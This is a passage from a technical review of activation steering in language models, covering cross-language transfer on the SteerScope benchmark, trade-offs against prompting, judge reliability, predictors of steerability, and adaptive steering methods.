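Another test measured the gains with 24 answers per concept, averaged over five random draws. The table compares them with the full-data gains in English from the language test.

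| Method | 2B, 24 answers | 2B, all 144 | 9B, 24 answers | 9B, all 144 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-PSR | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 1.18 |
| HyperSteer | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| LoRA | 0.39 | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.69 |
| Difference in means | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| FLAS | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.85 |

The two tests use different settings for generating text, so the comparison is rough. The two prompting methods help show how much the settings matter, since they use none of these answers and should otherwise score the same in both tests. Their gains differ by less than 0.08 between the tests, far too little to explain the large drops in the table.

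A-PSR needs more data to reach its best result, but with 24 answers it still has by far the largest gain of these methods in both models. With the same number, difference in means keeps over half its gain in the larger model and almost none in the smaller one. This is much worse than the result in Ding and colleagues' refusal test, but their reduced sets were probably larger, and their test only involved choosing between two written answers. Neither benchmark tests whether a vector built from few examples loses more of its effect when the language changes, and SteerScope doesn't vary the number of in-context examples.

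### Why prompting is hard to beat

Yang and colleagues also measured eleven side effects in English, including changes in relevance, fluency, knowledge, maths, social bias, truthfulness, and refusal of harmful and harmless requests. They expressed each change as a share of the measure's full range and averaged these shares. For example, a fall of 0.2 on the two-point fluency scale and a fall of 10 percentage points in maths accuracy both count as 0.1.

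Stronger steering generally expressed the concept more clearly but had larger side effects. No activation steering method, at any strength, expressed the concept more clearly than prompting did without also having a larger average side effect. At its chosen strength, A-PSR raised the concept rating by 1.20 in the smaller model and 1.30 in the larger one, with average side effects of 0.11 and 0.12.

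This conclusion could depend on giving all eleven side effects equal weight, so Yang and colleagues tried a million random sets of weights. In over 99.8 per cent of them, no other method beat prompting on both counts. When they drew weights concentrated on a few measures, the figure fell to 89 per cent in the smaller model and 92 per cent in the larger one.

Prompting doesn't beat A-PSR on both counts either, because A-PSR expresses the concept more clearly. A-PSR also has a higher overall score than prompting in both models, in English and in the other languages. A developer who cares most about the concept could reasonably choose A-PSR. Another option is simple prompting, which uses a blunter prompt. In the larger model, it had the highest concept gain of any method (1.45 in English, against 1.41 for A-PSR), though it reduced relevance more.

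These results update those of *AxBench* (2025), which introduced the 500 concepts and the overall score. In that study, prompting did better than every steering method tested, and stronger steering always reduced relevance. Later methods overtook prompting on the same benchmark. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) introduced A-PSR and reported an overall score of 0.87 in Gemma 2 2B, against 0.73 for prompting. A-PSR scored higher because it expressed the concept more clearly, but relevance fell noticeably in this model. SteerScope captures more of these losses because it measures a wider set of side effects.

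Heyman and Vandeputte offer an explanation for the strength of prompting. They compared a model's activations with and without an instruction in the prompt, for example an instruction to be sycophantic. The instruction changed the activations greatly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas a fixed vector pushes equally hard everywhere. Their methods instead use

h′ = h + α · max(0, w·h + b) · v

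where w and b are learned for each concept. The middle term makes the push depend on the activation h, and it can be zero. They train this formula to reproduce the activations that a prompt causes. In SteerScope, A-PSR learns from the same instructions that the prompting baseline uses, so it may have inherited its good transfer between languages from prompting.

SteerScope may be less fair to FLAS, which Yang and colleagues trained on only 500 concepts. Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026) used 16,000 in *Beyond Steering Vector*. On concepts not seen in training, they found that FLAS's score rose steadily with the number of training concepts and passed that of prompting somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500. This curve doesn't apply directly to SteerScope, which tests concepts that FLAS did see in training. But FLAS's English gain of 0.62 in the smaller model is well below the score of 1.03 that Jin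 and colleagues report for familiar concepts. More training might improve its results in other languages too.

The task also creates some of the conflict between concept and relevance. The prompts require the model to bring in the concept even if it is unrelated to the question, so a method that succeeds at this will often produce off-topic answers. Steering a model to refuse harmful requests or to flatter less needn't involve that conflict.

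### Whether the answers were in the right language

In the prompting tests, the model reads an English instruction followed by a question in another language, such as Korean, and may well answer in English. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) had to translate their prefix in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* because Qwen3-32B often answered in English when the prefix was English.

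SteerScope would not detect answers in the wrong language, because none of its three rating instructions covers whether the answer is in the language of the question. Yang and colleagues don't report a separate check. An English answer to a Korean question could get full marks for concept, relevance and fluency, though it might be useless to the person who asked. Prompting's retention of 1.00 might therefore be too high. One result is weak evidence of a switch to English. In the larger model, simple prompting raised fluency above the unsteered level by 0.12 in the other languages but by only 0.03 in English. Other explanations are possible, and confirming a switch would require reading the answers.

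Methods that steer activations may have the same problem, since they learned from English answers. Earlier studies suggest that its extent varies. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) steered how formal a model's writing was in nine languages, and about 90 per cent of the answers stayed in the intended language. Nearly all the others switched to English, and switching was more common when steering made the text informal. In *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026), steering changed the share of text in the target language by less than 1.5 percentage points in 37 of 40 settings. Both studies used automatic language identification, as does *CLaS-Bench*, and SteerScope could easily add the same check.

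### How far to trust the ratings

The evidence for using GPT-4o-mini as a judge comes from AxBench, where five people each rated 30 steered answers. The judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.58 with theirs, and the correlation among the people was 0.57. The judge therefore agreed with people about as much as they agreed with each other, which was only moderately. Yang and colleagues did not run this check in the four other languages.

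Judges can be inconsistent between languages. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had five models, including the larger GPT-4o, judge the same correct answers in up to 20 languages per task. Agreement between a model's verdicts in different languages averaged about 0.3, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. This figure somewhat exaggerates the problem, because a few stray verdicts lower the measure sharply when nearly every answer is correct. Consistency with English was generally higher for European languages, which would favour Italian and Spanish here.

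Comparing steered and unsteered answers in the same language removes any constant harshness the judge has towards that language. It doesn't correct for a judge that treats slight damage more severely in Korean than in English, which could make side effects seem to grow outside English. A second judge would be a useful check, but *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* found that most multilingual studies rely on a single judge.

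The choice of strength also favours English. For each adjustable method, Yang and colleagues picked the strength with the best overall score on the full set of English test prompts. This slightly inflates the English gain and so lowers retention. Prompting and LoRA are unaffected because they have only one setting. The effect of luck is probably small, since each choice was based on thousands of answers. A more serious possibility is that the best strength for English is too high for Korean.

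Yang and colleagues publish only the average of the four languages, so a method that works perfectly in Spanish and poorly in Korean would look the same as one that is mediocre in both. All four languages have plenty of training text, unlike Tajik and Bashkir, where the English refusal vector worked less well. Both models are small and from the same family, yet difference in means kept 46 per cent of its gain in one and 88 per cent in the other.

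## Internal measurements that might predict or prevent failure

Yang and colleagues needed thousands of generated and rated answers to measure how well each steering method in SteerScope works in other languages. Activations take much less work to collect, and reading them doesn't require a judge who understands Korean or Tajik, so it would be useful to predict from them when a vector will fail on new prompts. The measurements by Ding and colleagues are a reason for caution, because steering on encoded questions kept a consistent direction but did not control the answer.

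### Agreement and separation among contrast pairs

Braun measured how well the activation differences that make up a CAA vector agree, using their average cosine similarity to the finished vector. Differences that point in different directions partly cancel, so poor agreement also makes the vector short. If all the differences had the same length, the agreement would equal the vector's length divided by that length. For the behaviours that steered best in Llama 2 7B Chat, a typical difference was about twice as long as the vector, which corresponds to an agreement of roughly 0.5. For those that steered worst, it was over four times as long, which corresponds to an agreement below about 0.25.

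Braun also measured how far apart the two groups of activations lie along the line through their means:

d′ = |mean with the behaviour − mean without it| / √[½ × (variance with it + variance without it)]

If the means are at 1 and −1 and each group has a standard deviation of 0.5, d′ is 4 and the groups barely overlap. With a standard deviation of 2, d′ is 1 and they overlap heavily. Across 36 behaviours, higher agreement and higher d′ were both associated with larger steering effects and fewer questions on which steering backfired.

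Part of the link between vector length and effect size is automatic, because a short vector gives a weak push at strength 1. A higher strength could correct that. The link between vector length and backfiring is more informative, because a higher strength mostly changes the size of an effect, not its sign.

*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, by Bhattarai and Alhanai, extends this work to 38 datasets and six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. Its best predictor is a signal-to-noise ratio:

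SNR = (length of the steering vector)² / (total variance with the behaviour + total variance without it)

The total variance is the sum of the variances of all the numbers in the activation. If the vector has length 4 and each group has a total variance of 20, the SNR is 16/40, or 0.4. Bhattarai and Alhanai computed each measure for every combination of dataset and layer and compared it with steerability, the slope defined by Tan and colleagues.

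| Measure | What it describes | Correlation with steerability in the six models |
|---|---|---|
| SNR | Length of the vector relative to the spread within groups | 0.69 to 0.82 |
| Agreement | Cosine similarity of the differences with the vector | 0.63 to 0.82 |
| Manifold capacity | How few dimensions are enough to keep the groups apart | 0.47 to 0.76 |
| Intrinsic dimension | How many dimensions the differences occupy | 0.16 to 0.39 |

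The SNR correlation was still 0.74 after removing average differences between datasets or between layers. The correlation also depends partly on vector length, since the steering vectors kept their original lengths. But length isn't the whole explanation, because on the personality datasets SNR predicted steerability better than its numerator or denominator alone in five of the six models.

Bhattarai and Alhanai generated artificial activations with a known behaviour direction to find out what SNR detects. SNR correlated at 0.91 with how closely the extracted vector matched that direction. A low SNR may therefore mean that the contrast pairs failed to isolate the behaviour. Nobody knows the true direction in a real model, so this explanation is plausible but has not been demonstrated.

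### Why a good score may not carry over to new prompts

Neither Braun nor Bhattarai and Alhanai tested whether these measures predict steering on shifted prompts. They built each vector from some of the questions in a dataset and tested it on other questions from the same dataset. Bhattarai and Alhanai used the English half of SafetyBench, a set of safety questions that also exists in Chinese, so the Chinese half could be used to test a change of language.

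The separation of Chinese contrast pairs along the English vector would be a more relevant warning sign, but even that would miss one kind of failure. If a change of language lowers both groups' scores by the same amount, d′ stays the same, although the behaviour may no longer appear. Similarly, Aziz and colleagues found that one direction separated harmful from harmless requests well even in languages where the model seldom refused.

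Agreement among the differences also predicts steering reliability poorly when the format of the extraction prompts changes. Braun found that adding an instruction or in-context examples to these prompts made the differences agree more. With an instruction and no answer letter, ten pairs gave a nearly stable vector for most behaviours. Yet steering was no more reliable, and 29 to 43 per cent of questions shifted the wrong way, depending on the prompt type. This is probably because every pair contains the same two opposing instructions, so all the differences share whatever those instructions contribute.

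Braun also found that directions from trained classifiers separated the two groups almost completely, even for behaviours that steered badly. This is weak evidence that the model represents these behaviours clearly and the average difference misses them, because Braun measured the separation on the same 1,000 activations used to train the classifiers. With 4,096 numbers per activation, a classifier can almost always separate 1,000 activations perfectly, even if the labels are random.

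*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) aims to predict, before the model finishes its answer, whether steering will succeed, mainly to shorten the search for a good steering strength. A prediction made while the model processes the new prompt could, in principle, take into account features of that prompt that the extraction pairs lack.

### Different vectors with nearly the same effect

Experimenters often compare the vectors for two languages by the angle between them. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a reason to distrust such comparisons. They argue that a model's behaviour doesn't determine a unique steering vector. Their argument uses the Jacobian J, a table of how much each output logit changes when each number in the activation changes slightly. For a weak push,

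logits after steering ≈ logits before steering + αJv

Suppose that Ju = 0 for some other vector u, which means small movements along u don't affect the output. Then J(v + cu) = Jv for any number c, so infinitely many vectors steer as well as v. The vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) in the opening example are equivalent in this way if the output doesn't depend on the second number.

But the Jacobian depends on the prompt. A vector u with no effect on English prompts may affect Chinese ones, so two vectors that are interchangeable in English may not be in Chinese.

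To test the idea, Venkatesh and Kurapath built vectors for five traits, including formality and sentiment, in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. They added random vectors at right angles to each one and scored the answers with automatic classifiers. They measured the difference with Cohen's d, which divides the gap between two average scores by their standard deviation, and counted values below 0.2 as negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, d averaged 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen.

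The trait scores stayed similar but the outputs as a whole changed, so two vectors can have nearly the same effect on a trait and quite different side effects. Adding a random vector as long as the steering vector changed the logits by 54 to 105 per cent as much as steering did. Venkatesh and Kurapath stress that this change was smaller than the change from replacing the steering vector with a random one of equal length. But replacement moves the activation about 1.41 times as far, so if both were equally disruptive per unit of movement, the change from adding would be about 0.71 times the change from replacing. In Qwen the ratios were 0.67 to 0.73.

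Another comparison used vectors from PCA, which were often far from parallel to the difference-in-means vectors. For sentiment in Llama, the cosine similarity was −0.54, yet the two vectors had similar scores (d = 0.19). This is striking if both steered sentiment strongly, but two vectors that hardly steer would also have similar scores. In Braun's results, vectors from different prompt types tended to work well on the same behaviours but often helped different questions within a behaviour, so similar averages can hide differences between questions.

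Venkatesh and Kurapath then repeated the random-vector test on prompts with new topics and in new genres. Most differences stayed fairly small, and neither shift caused a breakdown. But for truthfulness and agreeableness, d reached about 0.7 on the ordinary prompts, far above their threshold and above the values in their first test. They attribute this to noisy classifiers for these abstract traits. The test compares v only with v + u, so if a change of topic made both vectors useless, d would be close to zero and they would be classed as equivalent. The test therefore doesn't show that steering still works when the topic changes, and it included no change of language.

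A low cosine similarity between English and Chinese vectors may therefore come from components that don't affect the behaviour. Ivanova's English and Bashkir refusal vectors were almost at right angles at the layer that worked best for English, yet the English vector still halved compliance in Bashkir. A high similarity doesn't guarantee success either. Suppose each vector has two components and only the first affects the behaviour. The vectors (0.3, 0.95) and (−0.1, 0.99) have a cosine similarity of about 0.92, but one strengthens the behaviour and the other weakens it. Applying both vectors to the same Chinese prompts, as Tan and colleagues did with changed English prompts, is a better test than measuring their similarity.

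### More strength or a lower maximum

When steering has less effect on new prompts, the vector may need more strength, or it may be unable to produce the full effect at any strength. Pharmacologists make the same distinction between a drug's potency (how large a dose it takes) and its efficacy (how large an effect it can have). *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) applies this distinction to vectors that developers tune in ordinary chat and then use in agents, which call tools and work in several steps.

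In this invented example, the gain from steering at strength s is

gain = M × s² / (s² + k²)

where M is the maximum gain and k is the strength that produces half of it. In chat, M is 80 percentage points and k is 2. One agent has the same maximum but needs twice the strength (k = 4). The other has the same k but a maximum of only 50.

| Strength | Gain in chat | Agent that needs more strength | Agent with a lower maximum |
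|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 5 | 10 |
| 2 | 40 | 16 | 25 |
| 4 | 64 | 40 | 40 |
| 8 | 75 | 64 | 47 |
| 16 | 79 | 75 | 49 |

At strength 4, both agents get 40 points of the 64-point gain in chat, so an experimenter who tested only that strength couldn't tell them apart. Doubling the strength restores the full 64 points in one agent but adds only 7 points in the other. Ding and colleagues' Chinese results and SteerScope's results outside English have the same problem because they use one strength per method.

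Pinto measured whole curves in six open models, using chat prompts and an agent setup with dummy tools. The table gives the strength at which each model reached the midpoint of its curve, for the four usable runs in which steering was meant to induce a behaviour. The units differ between models, so only the last column can be compared across models.

| Model | Midpoint in chat | Midpoint as an agent | Agent midpoint / chat midpoint |
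|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.84 | 5.85 | 1.21 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33.0 | 20.6 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2,320 | 1,434 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 17.8 | 17.5 | 0.99 |

Llama needed about a fifth more steering strength as an agent than in chat, while Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma needed over a third less. The ratio of agent gain to chat gain at a single strength does not show these changes clearly, because it depends on the strength chosen. In Qwen2.5 7B, the agent's gain was ten times the chat gain at one strength and 0.84 times at another. In all five cases where Pinto examined this ratio, steering looked stronger in the agent at some strengths and weaker at others.

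The fitted maximum effects were nearly the same in chat and in the agent, which suggests that the main change was in the steering strength required. Pinto doesn't draw that conclusion, partly because some runs were meant to remove refusals, and refusals can't fall below zero in either setting. The claim that the shift can go both ways is also fragile, because it depends on Llama alone, and Llama's confidence interval just includes zero under a stricter rule about which strengths to include.

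Testing more strengths can also mislead if the text becomes incoherent. In one OLMo run, the fitted curve implied that the agent needed 20 more units of strength than chat did, but the observed results crossed the halfway point about 4 units earlier than in chat. Incoherent text at high strengths had distorted the fit, so Pinto excluded the run.

Pinto also tried to predict the shifts from internal measurements made before the model generates any text. One predictor ranked the first four models, and then five, in the right order. Before testing Gemma, Pinto registered the predictor's forecast that the agent would need more strength, but it needed much less. Differences in activation size didn't explain the shifts either, because activations were smaller in the agent in every model examined, while the required strength rose in one model and fell in others.

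The additive formula of Bigelow and colleagues shows why even a midpoint has several possible explanations. With m as the strength, the behaviour becomes more likely than not at

m* = −[b + γN^(1−α)] / a

With the earlier invented values, m* is 2 without in-context examples and 0 with 16 of them, so examples of the behaviour reduce the strength needed. A change of language would raise m* from 2 to 4 if it halved the effect of the vector, from a = 2 to a = 1, or if it lowered the model's starting log odds from −4 to −8. Only the second change affects the unsteered baseline, so measuring that baseline would distinguish them.

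### Steering that adapts to the prompt

If the required strength varies with the prompt, the software could calculate it from the activation. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, use

h′ = h + (c·h + c₀)v

where v is an ordinary steering vector and the part in brackets replaces the fixed strength. They learn the list c and the number c₀ separately for each layer, usually from ten examples of the desired answers. The method can push less when the prompt already expresses the behaviour and more when it doesn't. Because v stays fixed, it can't directly correct a direction that no longer matches the behaviour.

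The 11 tasks tested included sentiment, refusal and step-by-step reasoning. With difference-in-means vectors, adapting the strength instead of keeping it fixed raised average accuracy from 69.0 to 82.2 per cent in Qwen2.5 7B, but only from 75.9 to 77.5 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B. With another type of vector, adaptation helped most with avoiding repetition, where average accuracy over four models rose from 58.5 to 93.8 per cent, and with step-by-step reasoning, where it rose from 42 to 76 per cent. It made almost no difference for positive sentiment or refusal, so the behaviours that people most often steer may benefit least.

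Adaptive strengths also worked surprisingly well along random directions. In Qwen, they reached 72.4 per cent, more than actual steering vectors did at a fixed strength. Much of the effect evidently comes from the learned list c, so the method is closer to a small amount of fine-tuning than it appears from the formula. Its success is therefore weak evidence that v represents the behaviour.

Hsu and colleagues drew their training and test prompts for each task from the same source, and their main experiments don't vary the prompt's language or the number of in-context examples. One task is translation from English into Chinese or French, where the other language is the intended output. A list c learned on English prompts could give the wrong strength for Chinese prompts, where c·h may change for reasons unrelated to the behaviour. SteerScope's results show that this isn't inevitable, since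 A-PSR adapts its push and kept nearly all of its English gain in other languages. FLAS also adapts its push but kept much less.

In *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026) extend the formula to two vectors at once, one for the output language and one for a behaviour. They built the behaviour vectors from English text alone and trained the two adaptive strengths together. The table gives scores averaged over nine models and 14 behavioural targets. Each score combines how well the output matches the intended language and behaviour with, where needed, its relevance.

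| Output language | Fixed strengths | Adaptive, trained separately | Adaptive, trained together | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 70.6 | 71.2 | 82.5 | 73.3 |
| German | 57.2 | 69.6 | 85.1 | 76.5 |
| Japanese | 42.3 | 51.2 | 80.4 | 63.4 |
| Arabic | 26.5 | 57.7 | 79.7 | 69.2 |
| Average of nine | 49.6 | 64.8 | 82.5 | 72.4 |

Joint training almost removed the gap between English and Arabic. It also damaged other abilities less than fixed steering strengths did. In two Llama models, average accuracy on four unrelated tests was 70.7 per cent without steering, 63.9 per cent with the jointly trained strengths and 41.6 per cent with fixed ones.

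The results show that English behaviour vectors can be useful when the answer is in another language, but they don't isolate the effect of a new prompt language. For most targets, the questions came from several languages, and each combination of output language and behaviour was trained separately. A low score for Arabic could mean that the behaviour was missing or that the answer wasn't in Arabic. Gurgurov and colleagues also report that the trained strengths transfer to six languages left out of training, including Chinese and Hindi. This is closer to the test a developer would need.

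Both comparisons probably somewhat overstate the benefit of adaptive steering. The fixed method uses the same strength at every layer, whereas CAA normally steers one chosen layer. Some of the improvement may therefore come from using different strengths at different layers rather than from adapting to the prompt.

Other methods let the direction change as well. In *FineSteer* (2026), each prompt's activation determines its own steering vector. *Shared relations, specific choices* (2026) cites steering vector fields, a method for context-aware control by Li, Li and Huang (2026). A vector field assigns a vector to every point in a space, so the steering direction can differ between activations. Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, instead alter the matrices used in attention, so the effect on the activations depends on the context. They found that settings that steered ordinary text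 more strongly also tended to steer agents more strongly. A variable direction could in principle correct a mismatch that changing the strength cannot fix, but the method would have to learn which direction suits Arabic prompts or prompts with fifty examples.
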